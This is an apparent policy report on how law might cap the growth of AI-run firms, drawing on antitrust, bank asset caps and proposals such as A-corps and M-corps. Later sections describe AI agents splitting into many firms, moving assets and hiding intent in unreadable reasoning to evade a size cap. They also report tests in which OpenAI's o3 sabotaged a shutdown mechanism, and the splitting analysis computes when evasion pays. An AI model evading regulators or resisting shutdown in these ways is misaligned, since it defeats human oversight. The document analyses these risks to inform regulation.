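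They also explain why antitrust law would have trouble with this. A 25% share is well below the usual threshold for monopoly. An agent might represent only 20% of the people buying torches, 15% of those buying tomatoes and 10% of those buying mugs, but a general retailer that sells all three would face the agent's combined buying power. Rules against price-fixing also fit badly, because each user has only picked the agent with the best deals and may not know that it pools its users' purchases.

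Agranat and Gal describe a mechanism but don't measure it, and the mechanism depends on whether the agent can carry out its threat to send customers elsewhere. If only a third of the retailer's agent-using customers would accept a substitute from another shop, the retailer risks losing about 8% of its sales, not 25%. If the agent sent the other customers elsewhere anyway, it would serve them badly and might lose them. The discounts also have a limit, since a retailer with a 3% profit margin cannot keep giving 10% off. Past some size, a larger agent would therefore get discounts little better than a smaller one's.

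American pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug prices for insurers and employers, are a human-run comparison. The three largest handle about 80% of prescriptions, which fits the theory. But they also grew through mergers, so their size is weak evidence that pooled bargaining power alone leads to concentration.

Bargaining power is also different from wealth, because the money still belongs to the users. How much the agent's provider accumulates depends on what it charges. A 1% commission on $100 billion of purchases a year would bring in $1 billion to reinvest. If competition forced commissions down, most of the gain from bargaining would go to users.

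Agranat and Gal want regulators to act early by preventing any one agent from consolidating buying or selling power, within or across markets. They acknowledge the economist Joseph Harrington's objection that it is a problem to condemn an agent's growth when it results directly from serving users well. It may be impractical to separate the code that pools purchases from the code that finds good deals, and regulators would then have to allow both or ban the agents. Buyers' agents could also help consumers against dominant sellers.

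### Would AI make antitrust obsolete?

In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) expects AI and related technologies to undermine all four assumptions on which antitrust law relies. The first is that competitive markets are the best source of information about what people want and who can produce it cheaply, but AI may predict demand better than prices do, or even shape it. The second is that competition is the best way to direct firms' incentives because nobody can regulate human motives directly, but programmers could give an AI a socially useful goal. The third is that very large firms are not inevitable, but Crane thinks software that scales almost without limit will produce a few "megafirms". The fourth is that courts can detect and stop anticompetitive conduct, but Crane thinks AI will find ways around the bans on collusion and exclusion.

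Crane's least convincing claim is that an AI's objectives are easy to discern because someone has to code them explicitly. Today's agents get their goals from training, and, as Hadfield and Koh warn, nobody can yet be sure what those goals are. This also weakens Crane's favoured solution, to treat the megafirms as public utilities and require their AI to maximise social welfare. A regulator would have no reliable way to check that an agent had adopted the required goal.

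The history of online platforms gives more support to the prediction of megafirms, but such firms are not inevitable either. If rivals can rent the same model and computing power, scalability helps all of them. One firm pulls ahead only if it has something that others cannot copy, such as a better model that its developer keeps private. Crane accepts that such forecasts are speculative and recommends no immediate steps.

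American courts had already decided to permit firms to grow by winning through lower costs before anyone had built a capable AI agent. Crane may well be right that AI-run firms will hide illegal conduct better than human-run ones, but a firm that grows this way doesn't need to hide how it grew.

### Monopoly without fault

The most direct way to change this would be a law against no-fault monopolisation, which would let courts act against a lasting monopoly however the firm had gained it. Crane traces the idea to the scholars who dominated American antitrust from the 1950s to the 1970s. They thought misconduct was too hard to police, so the law should prevent concentrated markets instead. The Chicago School, which replaced them, denied that concentration necessarily harms consumers and had more faith in policing conduct.

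Senator Philip Hart put a version of the idea before Congress in the early 1970s. His Industrial Reorganization Act would have presumed monopoly power where four or fewer companies made half of a market's sales, or where a company earned more than 15% a year after tax on its net worth for five years in a row. A company could have defended itself by showing that its power came solely from valid patents, or that a break-up would sacrifice substantial economies. Congress never passed the bill.

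The profit test matters more here because it does not depend on market share. A no-fault law without it would miss an agent with small shares of many markets. The agent in the worked example, which makes 20% a year and reinvests it all, would fail the test after five years, when it held only about 2% of all wealth. Alcoa, whose profits averaged about 10%, would have passed. But many ordinary successful companies now earn more than 15%, and a firm can lower its reported profit by spending more on research and advertising.

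Critics usually object that no-fault rules punish success. A firm approaching the limit might stop improving its products, or raise prices to drive customers away, and investors would put less money into new ventures if the best ones faced a break-up. Supporters can reply that a break-up need not be a punishment, since shareholders can receive shares in the new companies and nobody has to pay a fine.

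The objection is weaker for an agent with an open-ended goal, which would work hard even without the prospect of a monopoly. It still applies to the people who fund the agent. There is also less reason to intervene if monopolies usually fade without help from the courts. Stucke and Ezrachi cite a finding that half of American listed companies disappear within about ten and a half years, although many are bought by other companies and do not fail. The five large technology companies are exceptions, and an AI-run firm that reinvested everything and never lost its best manager might be another.

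Judges would also have to be willing to order break-ups without proof of wrongdoing, and they have been reluctant to order them even with proof. By September 2026 the two federal agencies had lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Even if a judge ordered a break-up, it might do little to slow an AI-run firm. If each new company kept a copy of the same agent, together they could keep growing as fast as the original firm.

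## Have governments capped the size of firms before?

A size cap is a legal ceiling on a firm's assets, market share or holdings. Unlike antitrust law, it does not require anyone to define a market or prove misconduct. The United States has two such caps in banking, but both apply only when a bank buys another company. The best precedent for stopping growth without acquisitions is an order that kept Wells Fargo, a large bank, from growing between 2018 and 2025.

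### Caps on bank mergers

The *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994* made it much easier for American banks to merge across state lines. To calm fears that a few banks would take over the industry, Congress barred regulators from approving an interstate purchase that would give the buyer more than 10% of the country's deposits.

A bank with more than 10% of US deposits could still compete for new ones (Fortune, 2023). JPMorgan Chase had already passed that threshold through organic growth by 2023, according to *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023). It then bought First Republic, which the law allowed because First Republic was failing, and gained $92 billion in deposits. The bank's next target is 15% of US consumer deposits, according to *JPMorgan aims to amass 15% of US consumer deposits*.

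Congress added a second cap after the financial crisis, in section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The section bars a financial company from buying another company if the combined firm would have more than 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. For most American firms, it defines "liabilities" as risk-weighted assets minus the owners' capital. Risk-weighting counts an ordinary business loan in full and a US government bond as zero. A bank with $100 of each and $10 of capital would have liabilities of $90 under this rule.

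The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011) confirms that neither cap stops a firm from growing organically. The regulation in the eCFR still applies only to a "covered acquisition".

No bank was near the 10% deposit cap in 1994. Mergers then brought three banks up to it, and Bank of America went over by buying institutions that the cap did not cover. *Market Share Caps*, from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against concentration, reports that the five largest banks' share of deposits rose from 12% to nearly 40% in fifteen years. The cap allows this, since five banks with 10% each would hold half of all deposits.

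The Council expected the caps to keep banks from growing far beyond 10%, because large banks had rarely gained much market share without buying others. JPMorgan's plans make that less certain even for human-run banks. Such a cap might never affect an AI-run firm, which would have less need for mergers.

### Seven years at $1.95 trillion

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Scandals in its car-loan and mortgage businesses followed. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank and Wells Fargo's supervisor, ordered the company to stop growing. In its *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed a strategy that emphasised sales and growth without adequately controlling the risks.

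The ceiling was the bank's total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank's average assets over any two consecutive quarters had to stay below it, so the bank could hold $1.97 trillion in one quarter if it had held $1.92 trillion in the quarter before. It could still take deposits and make loans. To end the cap, it had to improve its board's oversight and its risk controls, and then pass an outside review.

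The chief executive, Tim Sloan, hoped to satisfy the regulator by September 2018, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* But the bank had thousands of procedures to check. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* describes a manager who looked into a customer's complaint and found a mound of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank and the Federal Reserve also took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a remedy.

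Wells Fargo stayed under the cap partly by turning customers away. In the first quarter of the cap, it pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. It kept room for households' savings and businesses' payroll cash. It also sold $10 billion of student loans and its asset management business, although Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, said the cap was not the reason.

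The pandemic made it harder for Wells Fargo to stay under the cap. Deposits poured into banks, and its executives met daily to keep the bank within the limit. When the government asked banks to arrange emergency loans for small businesses, Wells Fargo calculated that it had room for only $10 billion. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap for these loans, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out.

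The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo limited the bank's assets but not how risky they were. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports that in 2018 the bank's assets fell by $56 billion, while risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of total assets. The increase was small, and risk-weighted assets still fell in dollars, but a firm at its cap can try to earn more by making riskier investments.

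Levitt estimates that Wells Fargo had missed about $36 billion in profits by early 2025, assuming it would have grown as fast as its main rivals and kept its usual profit margins. That assumption is optimistic for a bank with so many scandals. The difference in growth is clearer. During the cap, Bank of America and Citigroup each increased their assets by 44% and JPMorgan by 76%, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs*.

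The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 after a unanimous vote. It said that Wells Fargo had met every condition, including the outside review (Federal Reserve, 2025). Campbell, in *Wells shed its asset cap — but it isn’t clear why*, reports criticism of the regulator for letting the penalty last so long. *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs* reports that by the end of 2025 the bank had $2.15 trillion in assets and was growing faster than any of the other seven largest US banks.

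A government can therefore stop even a very large firm from growing organically. But the Federal Reserve already supervised Wells Fargo and received its accounts every quarter on a standard form. The bank also could not easily give up its banking licence to escape. Most businesses that an AI agent might run, such as shops, have no such supervisor.

The cap was also a penalty for poor controls, so it ended once the bank had fixed them. The same was true of a $434 billion cap that another US regulator put on TD Bank's American retail business in 2024 after money-laundering investigations. A regulator would have no reason to impose such a cap on an AI agent that kept excellent records and obeyed every rule, however rich it became.

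A temporary cap would also do little to limit long-run growth. The agent in the worked example reaches half of all wealth in about 28 years. If a regulator froze its wealth for seven of those years and its owners spent the profits, it would still reach half in about 36 years. A cap would have to be permanent to prevent this.

### Limits on what a firm may own

Other laws have restricted which businesses a firm may own without capping its size. Structural separation rules bar a firm from owning two kinds of business, or break up a firm that does. The most ambitious American example is the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which dealt with holding companies, firms whose business is owning other companies.

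By 1932 three groups of holding companies controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 generally limited a group operating in several states to one connected utility system and closely related businesses. The group needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to buy an interest in anything else. Karst's *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)* describes a "death sentence" clause that allowed the SEC to dissolve a company that failed to show within five years that it served an efficient local function.

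More than a hundred companies sued to stop the act. The Supreme Court upheld its registration rules in 1938, and the SEC had largely finished reorganising the industry by 1952. The act did not cap size as such, and it largely exempted groups confined to one state or area. In 1993, exempt groups owned 57.6% of the assets of investor-owned electric utilities, and groups under full SEC regulation owned 18.9%.

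This kind of rule could fill a gap in antitrust law, which does little about a firm with a tenth of every market. If an AI-run grocer needed permission to enter banking, farming or haulage, its growth would slow as the grocery market became saturated. Regulators would have to decide which businesses count as related, and the rule would have to cover businesses the firm starts as well as those it buys.

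Support for the 1935 act faded as the abuses that prompted it became rare. A GAO (1977) audit for Congress found that the SEC had narrowed the act's scope in administering it. In *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), SEC staff argued that the economies of scale lost under the act now often outweighed its benefits to investors. They preferred to repeal it while keeping regulators' access to the companies' books. Congress repealed the act in 2005 (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006).

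The Glass-Steagall rules, part of the Banking Act of 1933, separated banks that take deposits from firms that trade and underwrite securities. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' sister companies earn up to 5% of their revenue from securities business that was off limits to the banks, and it later raised the limit to 10% and then 25%. Congress repealed the main barriers in 1999, a year after Citicorp had merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a securities firm.

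The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and a 1982 settlement broke the company up. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms, and kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. The settlement also barred the regional firms from selling long-distance service until they faced enough competition. Congress replaced that ban with looser conditions in 1996. By the end of 2006 one of the seven had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken the AT&T name.

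After an AI-run firm is broken up, similar restrictions could limit each copy of its agent to a different territory or trade, which would at least keep the copies out of one another's markets.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants to separate the businesses that supply AI. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring cloud companies from developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that power most agents, and keeping model developers out of other AI-related markets. If lawmakers extended the second rule to ordinary trades such as retail, a developer could not reserve its best agent for its own shops. It would have to sell access to make money from the agent, and rivals could buy it too. This would reduce the growth-rate advantage that the selection argument depends on, but it would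 do little about a firm that runs a rented model better than anyone else.

### Size as a trigger for duties

The European Union's Digital Markets Act takes a milder approach, imposing extra duties on large companies. It covers digital services such as search engines, app stores, online marketplaces and virtual assistants. The European Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has either annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

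A gatekeeper must not rank its own products above those of rivals, and it must tell the Commission about planned purchases of other digital companies. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. The Commission can order a break-up or temporarily ban acquisitions only after repeated violations.

The act does not limit the size of a gatekeeper that follows the rules. It also leaves out many kinds of business, so an AI-run shop that sold only its own goods would not become a gatekeeper at any size. The reporting is the useful part for AI-run firms. A law could require any AI-run firm above a certain size to file quarterly accounts, as Wells Fargo did, so that a regulator would have the figures before it needed to impose a cap.

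Thresholds of this kind are clear and objective, but they create what the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls "cliff" effects. *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a market-oriented think tank, gives the example of a bank that grows from $10 billion to $10.1 billion and suddenly faces new supervision, price controls and costs. Banks therefore tend to cluster just below the line. This clustering is a drawback when a threshold only triggers paperwork, but a cap is meant to keep firms below the line.

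### What would a cap on an AI-run firm measure?

Lawmakers would have to choose what to count, and the bank caps show why this matters. A bank near the deposit cap could replace some deposits with other borrowing and stay the same size. The Council worried that this pushed banks towards less stable funding. Section 622 counts more kinds of liability, but it leaves out most insurers and securities firms with no connection to a bank.

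Total assets are the most natural measure for a cap on wealth, and accountants already know how to audit them. But the balance sheet may leave out what makes an AI-run firm powerful. A firm that rents its computing power and its model might own little more than inventory and cash. If it developed its own agent, accounting rules would often value that software at its development cost, or at nothing. An asset cap would therefore take effect only after the firm had turned its advantage into money, land or shares.

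Regulators could detect growth earlier by measuring computing power. Cloud companies know how much they rent to each customer, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But the same chips can run a shop or design a drug, and as models become more efficient, a fixed amount of computing power can support more business every year. A firm could also own a lot of farmland while using little computing power.

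The number of agents is the weakest of the likely measures. Software has no natural unit for counting agents, so a developer could describe the same system as one agent with a hundred tasks or a hundred agents with one task each. An inspector would have to examine the code and the records of what it did, and even then the count would reveal little about wealth.

A limit on spending authority, the amount an agent may pay out without human approval, is easier to enforce. A bank or card company can refuse a payment before the money leaves the account, whereas an audit finds a breach months later. But it restricts busy firms more than rich ones. A grocer that buys $10 million of food a month might make a profit of only $200,000, while an agent that owns $1 billion of land could grow richer as prices rise while spending almost nothing. People could also approve every payment without reading the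 requests.

An asset cap backed by spending limits therefore looks more workable than a cap on compute or on the number of agents. The assets would show how much the firm had accumulated, and banks could enforce the spending limits between audits. The cap would still fail if an owner could divide the assets among many companies.

Lawmakers would also have to choose whether to set a cap as a fixed amount or as a share of a total. The Wells Fargo ceiling was a fixed amount, so the bank and its regulator could check it from the bank's own accounts. A cap set as a share also requires an estimate of everyone else's size. The Council could give only a rough figure of $14.3 trillion for the liabilities that section 622 covers, because some companies did not calculate or publish the necessary numbers. Estimating all the wealth in a country, let alone the world, would be harder. A regulator could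 instead fix a dollar ceiling each year and set it low enough to allow for errors.

### What a cap would cost customers

Economists usually object that large firms are often large because they are efficient. If an AI-run shop sells an item for $8 and its competitors charge $10, every customer it turns away because of a size cap pays $2 more. Wells Fargo's business customers bore similar costs when the bank refused their deposits or could not arrange their loans.

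The evidence on how much efficiency is lost by capping the size of banks is mixed. According to the Council, most research using data from before 2000 found that the savings from size ran out between $100 million and $25 billion of assets, far below the size of the largest banks. Some later studies found savings even for the largest banks, though these were often modest. Few banks are that large, so estimates for them rely partly on extrapolating from smaller ones.

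Customers can also move to other firms. Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, cites research by Siddharth Vij and colleagues, who found that the cap made Wells Fargo lose deposits equal to 2.2% of all bank deposits. Many of these went to regional banks.

The objection may be stronger for AI-run firms because their savings from size may continue for longer. But if other firms can rent an equally good agent, customers lose little when one firm reaches its size cap. They lose most when the capped firm has a method nobody else can copy, and such a firm is also the most likely to outgrow the others.

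The harm from a cap also depends on how high lawmakers set it. A cap of 5% of the world's wealth would be far above the size of any company today, so it would not harm customers now. A much lower cap would take effect sooner and leave regulators more room for mistakes, but it would also restrict ordinary successful firms.

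## Could an AI stay under a size limit by splitting into many firms?

If a law capped every firm's assets at $100 million, an AI-run enterprise with $1 billion could comply by paying out $900 million to its owners. It could also use entity splitting, which means dividing one enterprise into many legally separate firms or agents so that each stays under the limit. For example, it could become ten firms with $100 million each.

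Suppose each firm costs $1 million a year to run as a separate company, and the enterprise earns 10% a year on its assets. Splitting lets it keep earning $90 million a year on the $900 million above the limit. Running ten companies costs $10 million, so the enterprise gains $80 million a year. If the penalty is forfeiture of the excess, the expected annual penalty is $900 million multiplied by that year's chance of detection. Splitting is therefore profitable unless the annual chance of detection is above about 9% (80/900).

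That target is modest, but it is based on the assumptions that investigators find all ten firms and seize everything above the cap. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 9% |
| The owners could earn 4% on the excess elsewhere | 5% |
| Each firm costs $10,000 a year instead of $1 million | 10% |
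| The enterprise moves half of the excess out of reach | 18% |
| The penalty is a $200 million fine instead of forfeiture | 40% |
| Investigators link only two of the ten firms | 80% |

The last figure is so high because two linked firms have only $200 million between them, of which they can forfeit $100 million. Making companies cheaper to run barely changes the result, since running costs were already small. The enterprise gains far more by making its firms hard to link.

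The AI must also keep adding firms as it grows. At 10% growth, ten firms at the size limit together earn $100 million in the first year, enough to bring an eleventh up to the limit, and the number of firms doubles about every seven years. Each new firm gives investigators another chance to find a link between them.

### Splitting by human owners

Indian states began to cap farmland holdings in the 1950s, often per person. Many landowners kept their estates by registering plots in the names of relatives, servants and people who did not exist. Under national guidelines from 1972, states were to count a family's land together. This dealt with transfers to a spouse or young children, but not to servants or invented people.

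Businesses also split to limit what they can lose in court. *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) involved a taxi business made up of ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian hit by one of the cabs sued the main shareholder personally. New York's highest court held that dividing the business in this way was not enough to make the shareholder liable.

Splitting is risky for human owners because they must trust other people. A servant who holds the title to a field can refuse to give it back, and the managers of ten companies may disagree or leave. An AI agent could instead put a copy of itself in charge of each company. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank expects owners to split their activity among many AI entities because creating one costs almost nothing, according to the abstract of his paper posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*,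 2026). His main concern is that these entities would have too little money to pay for the harm they cause, so he proposes adding up liability across all entities under common control.

### How officials count several firms as one

An aggregation rule counts separate firms as one when they share an owner or controller. Lawmakers who wanted to cap the size of AI-run firms could borrow from several existing rules of this kind.

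American merger filings group firms by their "ultimate parent entity", the person or company at the top of a chain of ownership. Someone controls a corporation if they hold at least half of its voting shares or have a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. A filing would have to combine the ten firms in the example if one investor owned them all, but not if the investor held 40% of each and could not appoint half of the directors.

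Banking law is stricter. A company controls a bank if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares, or if it controls the election of most directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. A contract to manage the bank may be enough for that finding, even if the manager owns no shares. This test would be useful against a company that supplied the same AI manager to ten firms and ran them all under contract.

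European Union competition law treats a group of companies as a single economic unit if the parent has decisive influence over the others. Courts presume this influence when the parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares. Otherwise, they examine whether the subsidiary decides its own conduct in the market or essentially follows the parent's instructions. They can consider economic and organisational links as well as legal ones. Because the group counts as one unit, fines can reach 10% of the whole group's turnover.

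### Ten owners and one goal

These rules work when somebody owns or directs the firms. Suppose instead that each of the ten firms has a different owner, but copies of one AI agent manage them all. Each copy has the same open-ended goal, to maximize the ten firms' total wealth. A merger filing would list ten ultimate parents. The American and European tests of influence require somebody who directs the firms, and here nobody does. The copies don't need instructions because each would make much the same decisions anyway.

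Human-run firms rarely behave like this, since each owner wants to keep the profits. Two grocery shops with different owners will compete even if both grocers learned the trade from the same teacher. Attentive owners would also restrain AI managers, since an investor whose shop kept selling stock cheaply to another firm would lose money and could replace the agent. The ten firms are likely to keep working together only if their owners ignore what they do, accept a fee not to interfere, or if the firms have no owners, as Argentina's bill would allow.

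Officials could instead treat all firms that use the same model as a single firm. But thousands of unrelated shops may rent the same model for bookkeeping or ordering, and a $100 million cap would then apply to all of them together.

American rules on buying control of a bank are closer to what a size cap would need. Investors who act in concert must count their shares together, and acting in concert can include knowingly acting in parallel towards the common goal of gaining control, even without an express agreement. Regulators can apply this rule because control of a bank is a specific goal, and they can track investors' shareholdings as they approach it. A shared goal of growth is much harder to use as evidence of acting in concert, because nearly every business wants to grow.

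### The Copperweld dilemma

Treating several firms as one can also shield them from part of antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two parties. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a jury found that a maker of steel tubing and its subsidiary had conspired to obstruct a new competitor. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have a single economic interest and so cannot conspire with each other under Section 1.

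If the ten AI-run firms count as one, they can legally agree on prices among themselves, but the cap applies to their combined $1 billion. If they count as ten, each is under the cap, but an agreement on prices would be illegal. The enterprise would benefit if officials treated it as one firm in a price-fixing case and as ten firms under the cap. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring that companies claiming to be a single firm in an antitrust case also count as one under the cap.

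The ten copies with different owners are a harder case. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court looked past legal form and considered whether an agreement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking". Copies that share a goal might argue that they are a single decision-making centre, although their firms' separate owners would weaken the argument. They might not need this argument, because copies that reason alike could avoid undercutting one another without making an agreement.

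### Counting agents by their goals

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that tracing AI agents to their owners solves only part of the problem. The paper calls this tracing "thin identity", which connects an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick identity" means sorting AI systems into separate agents, each with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent that misbehaved.

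They consider thin identity insufficient because an owner cannot monitor every decision. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, a law that could punish only Wal-Mart would do little to deter the next such employee. Likewise, punishing only an owner who took reasonable care would do little to deter an AI agent. Penalties on the agent itself could influence it even if it has no feelings, because losing money or computing power makes its goal harder to reach.

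Arbel and colleagues use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why goals matter. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna would confess to whatever Betty did, and might give Betty all her assets so that nobody could seize them. The twins need separate punishments if each cares only about herself, but must be punished together if they share a goal. Ten firms run by AI copies with a shared goal resemble the twins who share one.

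The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. Like other companies, it would be a legal person, and its owners would normally have limited liability. Its top manager would hold a secret digital key and could issue tokens that give helpers narrower powers. One token might let a helper inspect network settings, and another might let a helper spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid token would count as the A-corp's own act, so the company could not escape liability by blaming a rogue helper. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant public dealings, with a national registry to verify them.

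Arbel and colleagues expect agents to sort themselves by goal, so officials would not have to work out which agents share one. Their "resource constraint thesis" is that every agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything. A-corps would own these resources. If a manager gave full control of its A-corp to an agent with different goals, that agent could spend the company's money on its own goals, and the manager would have no legal way to recover it. Managers would therefore share broad powers only with agents whose goals they trusted.

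For example, one copy of Claude might run an A-corp and want to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another copy wants to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy might let the Copenhagen copy research car services to the airport but not buy anything, then give it more powers as trust grew. The Copenhagen copy might accept because it has no resources of its own.

Some managers would misjudge their partners. If two agents with conflicting goals each had full control of an A-corp, each would rush to spend its assets before the other did, and the A-corp would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose agents pursue a coherent set of goals.

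### Would agents with the same goal keep to one company?

This reasoning plausibly explains why agents with different goals would avoid sharing a company. Human founders also choose partners they trust, and firms often fail when their managers fight over money. But a size cap works only if agents with the same goal do not spread themselves over many companies, which this reasoning does not address.

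Arbel and colleagues respond in a footnote that registration and capital costs should discourage agents from creating an A-corp for every copy. They add that splitting would hinder a firm's work, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T faces no size cap, so it has no need to split to avoid one. In the example of the $1 billion enterprise, an extra company costs $1 million a year but keeps $100 million of assets under the cap, and those assets earn $10 million. A capital requirement would add little to the cost, because each company would already hold $100 million.

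Competition between A-corps could favour splitting. Under a cap, agents that kept to one company would stop growing at $100 million, while a group that split without getting caught would keep growing. After enough years, most of the wealth would belong to groups that had split.

Whether the cap works depends on what each copy wants. If each copy wants its own company to be as rich as possible, the ten copies are rivals. The original agent would give away $900 million by splitting and might never get it back, so the cap would work as intended. If the copies all want the group's total wealth to grow, the original agent loses almost nothing by splitting.

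There is only indirect evidence about which kind of goal AI agents will have. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies. But the tests concerned shutdown, not money, and a reaction to one added sentence in a prompt is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

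Arbel and colleagues also built an online simulation of how AI models respond to changing legal penalties. If the models respond as the researchers describe, a large enough forfeiture could deter an agent from splitting. Even then, agents with the same goal might not settle in one company.

A-corps would still help to enforce a cap. Their ownership would be public, so officials could easily find ten companies with the same declared owner. Signed records of transactions could also expose companies that repeatedly gave each other interest-free loans or sold to each other below the market price. But AI copies that shared a goal could grow for years without trading with each other, then pool their money. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps may accumulate resources, and do not present them as a limit on growth. They suggest that voters could respond with taxes or with licences that tie a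 company's size to its record of trustworthy behaviour.

### Companies that copy themselves

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) take a much less favourable view of AI-run companies. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They oppose legal personhood for AI and argue that giving it almost any rights would lead towards human disempowerment. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) points out that companies have gained many of the rights of persons over several centuries, and that an AI running a company would inherit them.

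Hoel and Aguirre call such companies machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them.

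Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many fake identities on a computer network, for example to outvote honest users. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can rule out such attacks only under unrealistic assumptions. Bitcoin limits the damage by giving users influence in proportion to their computing power, so extra accounts bring no extra influence. A size cap cannot work this way, because officials can't add up a group's assets until they know which companies belong to it. M-corps would also be real companies with the right to sue, unlike fake accounts.

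Like the critics of Argentina's bill, Hoel and Aguirre worry that prison would not deter an M-corp, which could break any rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. Prison matters less for a size cap if the penalty is forfeiture of $900 million, which would be enough to deter splitting at a 9% chance of detection. But forfeiture only works if officials can reach the money, so the transfers in the Marshall Islands scenario would weaken it more than having no human to imprison would.

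Lawmakers could ban splitting a firm to avoid the size limit. American law already makes it a crime to split a cash deposit to avoid the report that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. A similar ban could cover firms with different owners, but prosecutors would have to prove why the firms were separate. According to Markovic, an M-corp's intent might lie in millions or billions of documents recording its reasoning. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Hoel and Aguirre want to ban reasoning that people cannot read, and to make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm.

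Their main remedy is a rule that at least one named person must actually control each company and answer for what it does. This is stricter than the A-corp's requirement for a human owner, who could leave every decision to the agent. They also want a registry that ties each agent to a human supervisor, and suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

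Salib and Goldstein took a different approach in an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that basic private-law rights for AI systems, such as the right to hold property, are a necessary foundation for further regulation. Property gives an agent something to lose, which is also why A-corps could respond to fines. But an agent with a hundred companies has little to fear from losing one, so the argument is strongest if officials can already tell which companies belong to the same agent.

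California has adopted part of what Hoel and Aguirre want. Since January 2026, its law AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law helps a victim who has found the right defendant, but not officials trying to show that ten firms are connected.

Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the accountable human. In the example, the enterprise could pay ten such people $1 million a year each and still gain $70 million from splitting. But any of them could report the scheme. American securities regulators already pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases. At 10%, a person who exposed the whole enterprise would receive $90 million of the forfeited $900 million, which is 90 times the yearly pay for posing.

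## Is it illegal for AI agents to keep prices high without an agreement?

If an AI-run firm split into ten to stay under a size cap, the ten firms would lose profit by undercutting one another. They can avoid this without any agreement if their agents all learn that cutting prices lowers their profits. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high by reacting to one another. The extra profit can fund growth, and the firms can together earn roughly what one large firm would, while each stays too small to count as a monopolist.

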